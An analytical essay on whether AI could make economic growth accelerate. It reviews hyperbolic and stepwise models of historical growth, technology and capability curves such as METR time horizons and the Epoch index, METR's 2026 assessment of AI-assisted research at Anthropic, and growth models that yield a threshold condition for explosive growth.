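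Other fits have had the same difficulty. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) puts the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, data from 1300 to 1950 imply a singularity in the late twentieth century. When Roodman fitted the model to income per person, income reached infinity before 6600 BCE in the median simulated history. The model works tolerably for total output, which grew mostly because population did, but fails for income per person.

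### A few separate jumps

Growth may not have sped up smoothly. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of world output as three periods of roughly exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. In the model, it doubles every 6.3 years under industry, although the actual economy was still moving toward that rate and was doubling about every 15 years. Growth in each period was more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. The model's average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinite output in 2004.

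A curve with more adjustable numbers can follow the data more closely, so the better fit is less impressive than it sounds. Hanson's preferred version also puts the halfway point of the industrial transition at 2020, when its formula implies growth of between 5% and 6% a year. In Roodman's series, the world economy grew by about 3.6% a year in the 2010s. De Long's data, which Hanson used, include an allowance for new and better goods worth about 0.7 points a year, which explains only a third of the difference.

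Economic growth has jumped before and could jump again. Hanson calculates that if the next jump resembled the earlier ones, the world economy would start doubling about every two weeks, probably within a century. In the final version of his paper, he writes only that history "weakly suggests" something like this. Two transitions between economic periods and a comparison with the growth of animal brains are very little evidence to extrapolate from.

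A more recent version of this reading concerns total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technological progress, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that TFP rises by roughly equal amounts each year, rather than by equal percentages as in standard theory. The yearly amount jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If TFP goes from 100 to 102 to 104, its percentage growth rate falls, and it keeps falling until the next jump. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds the same pattern across countries and periods, and reports that professional forecasts fit it better than they fit exponential growth. On this account, slow growth should be expected between jumps.

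### Garfinkel's critique

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) challenges the hyperbolic growth hypothesis, which holds that the economy's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size until the twentieth century. Garfinkel argues that the data are too poor to show whether growth was accelerating much in the run-up to the industrial revolution, and that Kremer's main regressions establish only that population growth has increased, which was already well known. Garfinkel also gathers radiocarbon studies in which the arrival of agriculture brought distinct accelerations in different regions, which doesn't look much like one smooth global curve.

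In the discussion that followed, Garfinkel called Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative but thought a messier one was more likely. Growth within each era may have followed no simple pattern, with a rough limit on its speed. Changes in climate and human biology probably explain most of the population changes before farming.

Roodman replied that the exact proportion hardly matters. Growth that rises with the 0.55 power of output takes off more slowly than Kremer's, but it still accelerates without limit. He also defended Kremer's statistics. Any curve fits any data if its errors are attributed to chance, so the useful test is whether the errors look random, and Kremer had run that test. But Roodman's own curve fails it, because its errors come in streaks. He granted that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes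 are over.

Another participant in that discussion offered a way to reconcile the two readings. If a small region grows faster than the rest of the world, it barely changes the world total at first, but world growth rises quickly once the region makes up a large share of output. Smooth progress in one place can therefore look like a jump in the global figures.

Population data only weakly support the smooth curve. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko finds that population first grew exponentially, at a rate equivalent to doubling about every 2,100 years, and entered its hyperbolic phase only around 1700. Even Holden Karnofsky, who relies on the feedback between people and ideas to argue that this century could be the most important in history, calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" in *A note on historical economic growth*. That seems about right.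 Growth has changed enormously, which is enough to support the first premise, but the record is too thin to predict when it will change next.

### Steady growth at the frontier, slower growth in the world

The figures for the last 150 years are far better, and they count against extrapolating an acceleration. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year throughout. Growth has been steadiest in the United States, where the Great Depression was the only major interruption. Davidson notes that it has been less steady elsewhere. French income per person, for instance, grew by 4% a year between 1950 and 1973 and by 1.3% a year from 1973 to 2019. But neither country shows the sustained rise in growth rates that hyperbolic growth requires.

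World economic growth has slowed since the 1960s. In Roodman's series it averaged 5.0% a year in the 1960s, 3.8% in the 1970s and 3.1% in both the 1980s and the 1990s, then rose to 3.9% in the 2000s and slipped to 3.6% in the 2010s. More than half of the fall between the 1960s and the 2010s comes from slower population growth, and the rest from slower growth in income per person. Poorer countries catching up with richer ones has also raised growth in income per person, and that can't go on indefinitely.

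Magnus Vinding argues in *The future of growth* (2017) that the fastest growth in history may already be behind us. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen by almost half. He writes that, apart from rare fluctuations, growth had always been faster after three doublings, so the slowdown looks unprecedented.

Roodman's series contains a possible precedent for the modern slowdown in growth. World output around the year 500 was about eight times as large as in 2100 BCE, but no larger than in the year 200. Over the first millennium as a whole, it grew about a third more slowly than it had around 2100 BCE, and growth later picked up again. The ancient figures are much too rough to refute Vinding, but the same figures make the modern slowdown look unique. Vinding claims only a "non-trivial" chance that growth has already peaked.

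Critics of growth misread these curves too. Naudé takes figures from Roodman's extrapolation and attributes them to growth of 2% a year, but they would require average growth of 11% a year from 2019 to 2037 and 58% a year from then until 2046. He then has output rising 62-fold in one year, to $1.9 quintillion in 2047, although an economy growing at 2% a year takes about 35 years to double. He also writes that the world economy has doubled about every 35 years since the 1950s, but in Roodman's series it has doubled about every 18. His view that growth must eventually end doesn't depend on these figures.

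### The demographic transition

The loop in Kremer's model broke when more output stopped leading to more people. As the richest countries grew richer, people there began to have fewer children, which demographers call the demographic transition. Davidson dates the break to about 1880. Poorer countries followed later, and the worldwide average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

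Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation for why richer people have fewer children. Advancing technology makes education more valuable, so parents invest more in each child and have fewer of them. If that is right, advancing technology eventually slowed population growth after having sped it up.

Davidson thinks this explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. Before the break, people, equipment and technology all grew because output grew, and together they gave increasing returns. Afterwards, higher output still led to more equipment and better technology, but without the extra people this wasn't enough to keep growth accelerating. The number of researchers kept growing exponentially, but each further 1% improvement in technology took more research than the one before. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so income per person grew at a steady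 rate.

Roodman finds the steadiness harder to explain. If growth per person depends on a growing population, it ought to slow when population growth does. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but growth in income per person hardly changed. One possible explanation is that a rising share of people went into research, so the number of researchers grew faster than the population. That share can keep rising for a long time, but it can't exceed 100%.

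Davidson draws two different forecasts from the same theory. If people remain the source of new ideas, slower population growth should eventually mean fewer additional researchers and slower income growth, and he considers stagnation this century highly plausible. If AI systems can stand in for the missing researchers, the old feedback loop between new ideas and economic growth could start again.

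## Technology curves and what they say about output

Past economic growth can't show whether AI systems will make up for the missing researchers, so growth optimists also point to graphs of technology. These graphs are based on much better data than the figures for ancient economies, and they rise far more steeply than output. But they measure the speed of computers, the abilities of AI models or the sales of AI companies, all of which can grow enormously while the economy grows at its usual rate.

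### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. The points curved upward even on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil estimated that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

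The curve joins five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepted that each one follows an S-shaped curve, levelling off as it reaches its limits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, belongs to the fifth technology, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. But whenever one technology had slowed in the past, another had taken over, and he thought three-dimensional chips would be next.

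Kurzweil explains the pattern with a feedback loop in which better computers help engineers design still better ones, which gives exponential growth. Spending on computers also grows exponentially, and the two effects together give doubly exponential growth. He uses "singularity" in the looser sense, and writes that growth rates will stay finite and only look infinite to people whose minds haven't been enhanced.

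Computing power per dollar has since grown more slowly than the 2001 formula predicts. Under the formula, it would now be rising about 2.2-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, puts the increase at about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. That means doubling about every 20 months, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

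Kurzweil also applies the law to the whole history of life and technology. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, new animal body plans took tens of millions, and the earliest tools took tens of thousands. By the year 1000 a major change took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. From this he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

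This version of the law is much weaker, because "major change" has no unit and the shape of the curve depends on which changes go on the list. Suppose a writer picks three milestones from the last hundred years, three from the nine hundred years before that, and three from the nine thousand before that. The gaps between milestones then shrink about tenfold at each stage, and progress seems to accelerate up to the day of writing. A writer who chose milestones the same way in 1900 would have seen progress accelerate up to 1900. This habit is natural, because people remember recent inventions separately but use a single word such as "fire" for thousands of years of small improvements. The graph of computers is better evidence because it uses instructions per second and dollars, which leave much less room for this kind of selection.

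### Why S-shaped curves are hard to spot

The standard equation for an S-shaped curve is dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling and r is the proportional growth rate at the start. While y is far below K, the curve is almost exactly exponential. When y reaches a tenth of K, its proportional growth rate is still 90% of r, and noisy data could easily hide the difference, but y can double only three more times.

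An exponential fit is therefore poor evidence that the ceiling is far away. Kurzweil replies that a new technology will raise the ceiling. By his count this has happened at least four times in computing, so a fifth is plausible, but the next technology may not be ready when the current one slows.

### The length of tasks that AI can finish

METR, a non-profit in California, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need, however long the AI takes. METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's time horizon.

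Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the appeal of measuring AI progress by how long tasks take people. Models soon get nearly full marks on an ordinary test, and their scores on the harder test that replaces it can't be compared with the old ones. Human working time puts both tests on one scale. The shortest tasks in METR's original set, 66 in all, take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the longest are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

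The early results lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with the time horizon doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, finds a doubling every three and a half months among more recent models, or about tenfold growth a year. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, gives a doubling time of four months.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, a record at the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At the 80% success rate METR also measures, its time horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. New models can therefore show large gains at one success rate and little progress at a higher one, and many employers would find even 80% too low.

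METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test new models. Its margin of error for Opus 4.5 extended beyond 20 hours, probably because it had so little test data. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, but the longest task takes only about 30 hours, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 4 hours 49 minutes to more than 38 hours in a year.

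Test results can also overstate how useful the work is. A separate study listed in METR's *Notes* found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' code that had passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. A model that scores 165 is 15 points ahead of GPT-5, but it makes no sense to call it 10% better.

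Epoch built a similar index from mathematics tests, using a formula in which each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor. If points rise steadily, the odds therefore grow exponentially, as in Ord's example of chess ratings.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had been improving by 6 points a year. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. The record is about five months ahead of the line, but one model at the edge of the range doesn't establish a new trend.

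Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve, including a hyperbola, to early data and checks how well each predicts later data. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for other models. Several curves that keep steepening did nearly as well, so the data can't rule out continuing acceleration. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

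All three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those subjects, which makes it easier to train models on them. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check, which includes a great deal of paid work.

### AI company revenue

Revenue is closer to economic output, because customers have to think the product is worth paying for. Todd adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, and finds that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The revenue curve is therefore getting steeper even on a logarithmic scale.

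Most of the steepening could come from adding two companies' revenues together. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The combined rate can't exceed tenfold unless at least one company grows faster than that.

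Revenue can also differ from the value customers get. Todd expects revenue to be lower, if anything, because competition from freely available models keeps prices down. But customers would otherwise have spent some of that money on something else, and that part adds little to GDP.

If revenue kept growing eightfold a year from $100 billion, it would pass the current output of the whole world in about three and a half years. Either revenue growth slows soon or the world economy grows explosively, and the revenue curve doesn't show which will happen.

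### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from one company, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR studied the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

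The estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build the models, didn't cause the speed-up. It thinks AI's help with research is probably the main cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers, though METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

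Anthropic's staff reported much bigger gains. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because respondents had put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

A large increase in the amount of code written can lead to a much smaller increase in total output. Anthropic's figures show that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa uses a standard economic model to estimate that this would multiply total research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time. Even this estimate assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before.

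METR acknowledges weaknesses in the finding of a twofold speed-up. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said the details could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

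Still, this is much better evidence than an outsider could get from released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away, and he expects that it would probably kill everyone. Many growth optimists would accept much of his reading of the curve.

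### Why a capability curve is not an output curve

Desktop computing power has risen about 100-million-fold since the 1970s, or roughly 45% a year. Productivity growth stayed near 2% a year. At that rate, an hour's work produces about 2.7 times as much after fifty years, and computers account for only part of that increase.

Much of the gap arises because an improvement in one input raises total output roughly in proportion to that input's share of costs. If computers make up 1% of an economy's costs and improve by 45% a year, they add about 0.4 percentage points to growth. As computing gets cheaper, people can buy far more of it without spending a larger share of their income. The rest of production still depends on things that computers haven't sped up, and these can limit total output.

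AI also speeds up work more than it increases the work's value. In a May 2026 survey of people who use AI at work, METR asked separately about speed and value. The answers can differ partly because people use AI for jobs that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. An analyst who writes ten reports in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but if readers wanted only two of them, the gain in value is much smaller.

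Growth optimists reasonably reply that earlier computers did a narrow range of work. AI that could do most of what people do would affect a far larger share of costs, so the old ratio between computing and productivity might not hold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task is falling at least fourfold a year. If it keeps falling fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000 in ten years, even if AI never learns to do anything new. But they add that any tasks still needing people would then become the bottleneck. Output depends most on how much of the economy's work AI can do, which none of these curves measures.

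### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the further claim that AI will then improve itself until it is thousands of times more intelligent than people. That would require intelligence to keep growing extremely fast over several orders of magnitude, and Thorstad thinks defenders of the claim have given far too little evidence for such growth.

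Part of the argument is that good ideas get harder to find. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put vastly more labour and money into chip research, whose productivity fell eighteen-fold. AI researchers would face the same difficulty, since the problems themselves get harder. Physical limits also constrain progress, and a single slow step can limit a whole process. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole runs only ten times as fast.

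Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

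That last point is weaker than it looks, because a linear gain in chess rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to name a measure of performance that rises exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate. But it measures tasks in hours of human work, which may not be the right scale for intelligence either.

The 2026 evidence counts against Thorstad's scepticism about the start of AI self-improvement, and gives anyone who dismissed the idea as far-fetched a reason to think it more likely. AI is already speeding up AI research at one leading company, and METR saw no sign of strong diminishing returns or of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about this, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

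The evidence is much less informative about how long the process can last, which is Thorstad's main concern. He criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for inferring a general law from one early episode in computing, and inferring one from a single year at Anthropic would be open to the same criticism. Doubling the pace of research is also a much smaller change than multiplying intelligence by a thousand.

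At least one of the trends behind recent AI progress has to slow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better hardware contributes a 1.5-fold gain, better algorithms 3-fold and higher spending on computers 2.5-fold, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold. If spending kept growing at that rate for another ten years, it would increase about 9,500 times. Starting from $100 billion a year, it would reach $950 trillion a year, several times current world output. If spending stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving, the amount of AI work a given budget buys would still rise about a millionfold in a decade.

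## How AI could make growth accelerate

Cheaper AI raises output only where it can do work that people do now. In many economic models, growth speeds up enormously if AI can do most of that work. Standard economics therefore supports the second premise of the accelerationist case more than its online advocates might suggest. But the models depend on a few numbers that nobody knows well, above all how quickly research runs into diminishing returns.

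### Workers that output can pay for

Davidson calls an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because firms can invest part of their output in more machines. Labour was also accumulable when more food led to more people, but the demographic transition ended that.

AI could make it possible to accumulate labour again. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any job a person can do, at lower cost. An economy short of workers could then build more of them instead of waiting twenty years for people to grow up. This would restore the old loop between ideas and output.

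The loop makes growth accelerate because ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Copying every factory in the world, along with its machines and workers, would double output without any new ideas. If the ideas also improved, output would more than double. When output is reinvested in workers, machines and research, each doubling can therefore lead to more than another doubling, unless better ideas become too hard to find.

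Treating AI as equipment leads to the same conclusion. Extra computers soon stop helping an office worker, but if the computers can do the office work themselves, the tenth may be as useful as the first.

Davidson also found that growth theory gives little reason to expect a steady 2% a year forever. In most models of steady growth, some parameter has to take one exact value, and growth explodes if it is slightly higher or dies away if it is slightly lower. He put about 75% probability on the explanation that growth has been steady because a growing population kept supplying more researchers, which is also why he thinks growth could stagnate without AI.

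One objection is that growth of 30% a year is far outside all experience. Even China never sustained more than about 10%. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have led people before 1400 to rule out growth of 0.3%, and people before 1900 to rule out 3%. This is a fair point, but the last tenfold increase in the growth rate took about five centuries, and the early figures are unreliable.

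In 2021 Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He multiplied a chance of over 30% that sufficiently capable AI would arrive in time by a chance of over one in three that it would then cause explosive growth. AI has since advanced so fast that the 30% figure looks very low. If such AI were certain to arrive in time, his estimate of the chance of explosive growth would rise to over one in three.

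### Three routes to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, separate three mechanisms, any of which might work if the others failed.

The first is Davidson's loop, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quantifies. Research has diminishing returns for two reasons. Later discoveries take more effort than earlier ones, which the paper calls "fishing out", and researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work, which it calls "stepping on toes". Economists can combine the two effects in one number, β, the percentage increase in research effort needed to improve technology by 1% in the long run. A widely used estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies a β of about 3.1 for the American economy as a whole, so 1% more research effort eventually improves technology by about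 0.32%.

Now suppose AI can do all work. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1% more of every physical input that money can buy. If output grows at rate g, physical inputs and research effort can also grow at g. The inputs then add dg to the growth of output, and better technology adds g/β. The loop gains strength if

d + 1/β > 1.

With 1/β at 0.32, growth explodes if d is above 0.68. Copying every factory along with everything it uses would give a d of 1. Growth can therefore explode even if inputs that nobody can copy, such as land, keep d well below 1.

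The second mechanism needs no new technology, because the economy could grow by building many AI workers. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, and price an AI worker with that much computing power at about $15,000. To grow that fast, an economy would then need to save 20% of its output, as Western countries have done in the past.

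That calculation is somewhat too favorable to the argument. It ignores the fact that chips wear out, and Erdil and Besiroglu add that if 30% of them had to be replaced each year, the economy would need to save about 40%. That is probably the better figure, since they price computing on the assumption that a chip lasts three years. Some East Asian countries have saved that much. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. An industrial robot cost about $100,000, and adding that to the price of every AI worker would raise the required saving rate to 83%. But a lot of work needs no body, and the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years.

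The last mechanism is a temporary surge in growth. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks almost for free and people move into the other 10%. Under moderately pessimistic assumptions about how much the tasks depend on one another, output rises 100-fold. If that took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year over that period, even if it then returned to 2% permanently. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than the other two because it assumes almost unlimited AI work. They estimated that the computers that existed when they wrote could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

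They then consider nine objections. They think regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, unreliable AI and faulty statistics are each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They think the growing difficulty of research, a taste for human-made goods, the modest effects of earlier inventions and physical limits are each very unlikely to do so. On regulation, they point out that England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints, skilled workers left anyway, and by the 1840s England had given up the bans. Slow automation would be a more serious obstacle. If AI raised output 10,000-fold but took 80 years, growth would average only about 12% a year.

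If each of nine obstacles had an independent 10% chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance that none would prevent it would be only 39%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true chance is higher because the obstacles are correlated: AI clever enough to get round one could probably get round others. They conclude that, if AI can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

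### Automating production and automating research

AI might automate factories and offices before laboratories, or the other way round. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a survey of economic models, finds that the two kinds of automation have quite different effects.

Automating production alone would raise growth sharply in almost any standard model. In the simplest case, machines can do everything workers do, and output is

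Y = AK + BL,

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are their productivities. Machines can make more machines, so growth no longer depends on the supply of people. If each machine makes enough in a year to pay for one copy of itself, and its owner reinvests 40% of that, the stock of machines grows by 40% a year, less wear and tear. This requires no technological progress. If technology also improves, A rises and growth accelerates, so that the machines might double in number one year and triple the next.

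Scarce land and minerals make the effect smaller but don't remove it. Owners of natural resources receive less than 5% of income. In Trammell and Korinek's model with land, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the income share of inputs that the economy can't accumulate. Today that share is about two-thirds, mostly labour, so technological progress of 1% a year gives growth of 1.5% a year. If machines replaced labour and land were the only such input left, with a share of 5%, the same progress would give growth of 20% a year.

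This also doesn't require robots to keep getting cheaper. If someone can build machines that do all work at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect a period of rapid growth at some point, though the argument doesn't establish when.

Automating research while people still do the rest of the work has a much less certain effect. Higher output would pay for more AI researchers, but with 1/β at about a third, 1% more research effort improves technology by only about a third of a per cent. The resulting output pays for a third of a per cent more research effort, which improves technology by a further ninth of a per cent, and so on. The series 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … adds up to 1.5, so in the long run technology grows one and a half times as fast as before, which is a real gain but far short of an explosion.

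Growth could accelerate much more dramatically in the short run. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, and the stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a scenario, described as conservative, in which total research effort grows about fivefold a year for a decade once AI has caught up with people, a ten-million-fold increase overall. Even with a β of 3.1, that increase would eventually make technology about 180 times as productive. A temporary burst of research on that scale could also produce the machines that automate production.

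Trammell and Korinek describe competition as another reason for doubt. A company that invents a better process profits from it only until somebody invents a better one. If inventions came faster and faster, each would earn money for less and less time, until nobody had a reason to pay for the next. In some models this effect limits growth however cheap research becomes.

### The condition for an explosion

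AI companies have an especially strong reason to automate research into AI software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that if this loop can accelerate on its own, a chip shortage won't prevent a sudden increase in AI capabilities.

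Software is only one of several loops. AI can also help design chips, do ordinary research and produce the goods that pay for this work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model and derives a condition for growth to explode. A simplified derivation needs only the growth rates.

Let f be the share of a sector's tasks that AI does, written f_Y for ordinary production, f_S for software research, f_H for hardware research and f_A for general research. Each kind of research has its own β. Capital's share of income is α, and labour's is 1 − α. The total amount of AI work depends on the quality of the software and on the quality and number of chips.

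Suppose the amount of AI work grows at rate x while the number of people stays the same. Effort in software research then grows at f_S·x, so software improves at f_S·x/β_S. Likewise, chips improve at f_H·x/β_H and general technology at f_A·x/β_A.

The number of chips grows as fast as output, because output pays for them. Writing g for the growth of output, and letting capital grow at g too,

g = f_A·x/β_A + αg + (1 − α)f_Y·x.

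The three terms are the contributions of better technology, more capital and more AI labour. Solving for g gives

g = f_Y·x + f_A·x/[(1 − α)β_A].

Adding the growth of software quality, chip quality and the number of chips gives the growth in AI work that the original growth x makes possible. If the total is greater than x, the loop feeds itself and growth accelerates. Dividing by x leaves the condition:

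f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/[(1 − α)β_A] > 1.

Each term measures how much more AI work one loop produces when AI work increases by 1%. The loops' effects add together, so growth can explode even if no single loop is strong enough to cause this alone.

Take β as 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research, with a labour share of 0.6. The left-hand side becomes f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.54f_A, which gives these thresholds:

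| Where AI does some of the work | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100%, which only reaches the edge |
| Ordinary production only | 100%, which only reaches the edge |
| General research only | Not possible |

At the edge, where the sum is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate, which can still be very high. Trammell and Korinek's self-copying machines are an example, since they grow exponentially as long as technology stays the same. When one loop is already at the edge, even a small amount of automation elsewhere, or continued progress by human researchers, is enough to make growth accelerate.

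A threshold of 13% is surprisingly low, but an economy that crosses it needn't explode soon. For software research alone, the timing depends on β_S. If that research is fully automated, software quality doubles in the first year, and there is no penalty for adding researchers, then software quality reaches infinity in about 3.4 years when β_S is 0.5, about 15 years when it is 0.9, and about 145 years when it is 0.99. All three cases meet the condition, but the last takes longer than a human lifetime.

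Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case calibrated to recent trends in AI, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in each of the other sectors. In the simulation, growth reaches a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. With the values above, the left-hand side of the condition is 1.33 here. Software contributes 1, hardware 0.25, and ordinary production and general research together less than 0.08.

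The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so its six years are not a forecast counted from today. METR found in autumn 2026 that most of AI's contribution to research at Anthropic still came from assisting people. The condition also assumes that tasks AI does well partly make up for tasks it can't do. Davidson and colleagues report that weak links, the tasks that hold back everything else, don't overturn their result if automation spreads fast enough.

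### How much to trust the numbers

The thresholds are low mainly because of hardware. If AI did every task in every sector, the left-hand side would be 7.5, and hardware research would account for 5 of that. The β_H of 0.2 comes from the history of Moore's law. Trammell and Korinek report that chip efficiency grew about five times as fast as the workforce that improved it. But chip makers may also have benefited from progress in other industries, such as better lasers and materials. If half of the improvement came from those industries, the true β_H would be 0.4. The threshold for equal automation everywhere would then rise from 13% to 20%, and the threshold for hardware research alone from 20% to 40%. With a β_H of 1, the first threshold would be 28%.

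Better chip designs also have no effect until somebody makes the chips. The time this takes affects how soon growth accelerates, but not whether the sum exceeds 1.

The figure for general research is also uncertain. Bloom's estimate comes from a period when research was expanding and the new researchers were, on average, less skilled. AI companies can avoid this problem by running copies of their best system. According to Trammell and Korinek, an analysis by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that corrects for this effect gives a 1/β of about 0.6, nearly twice Bloom's figure. Using it lowers the 13% threshold only to about 12.5%.

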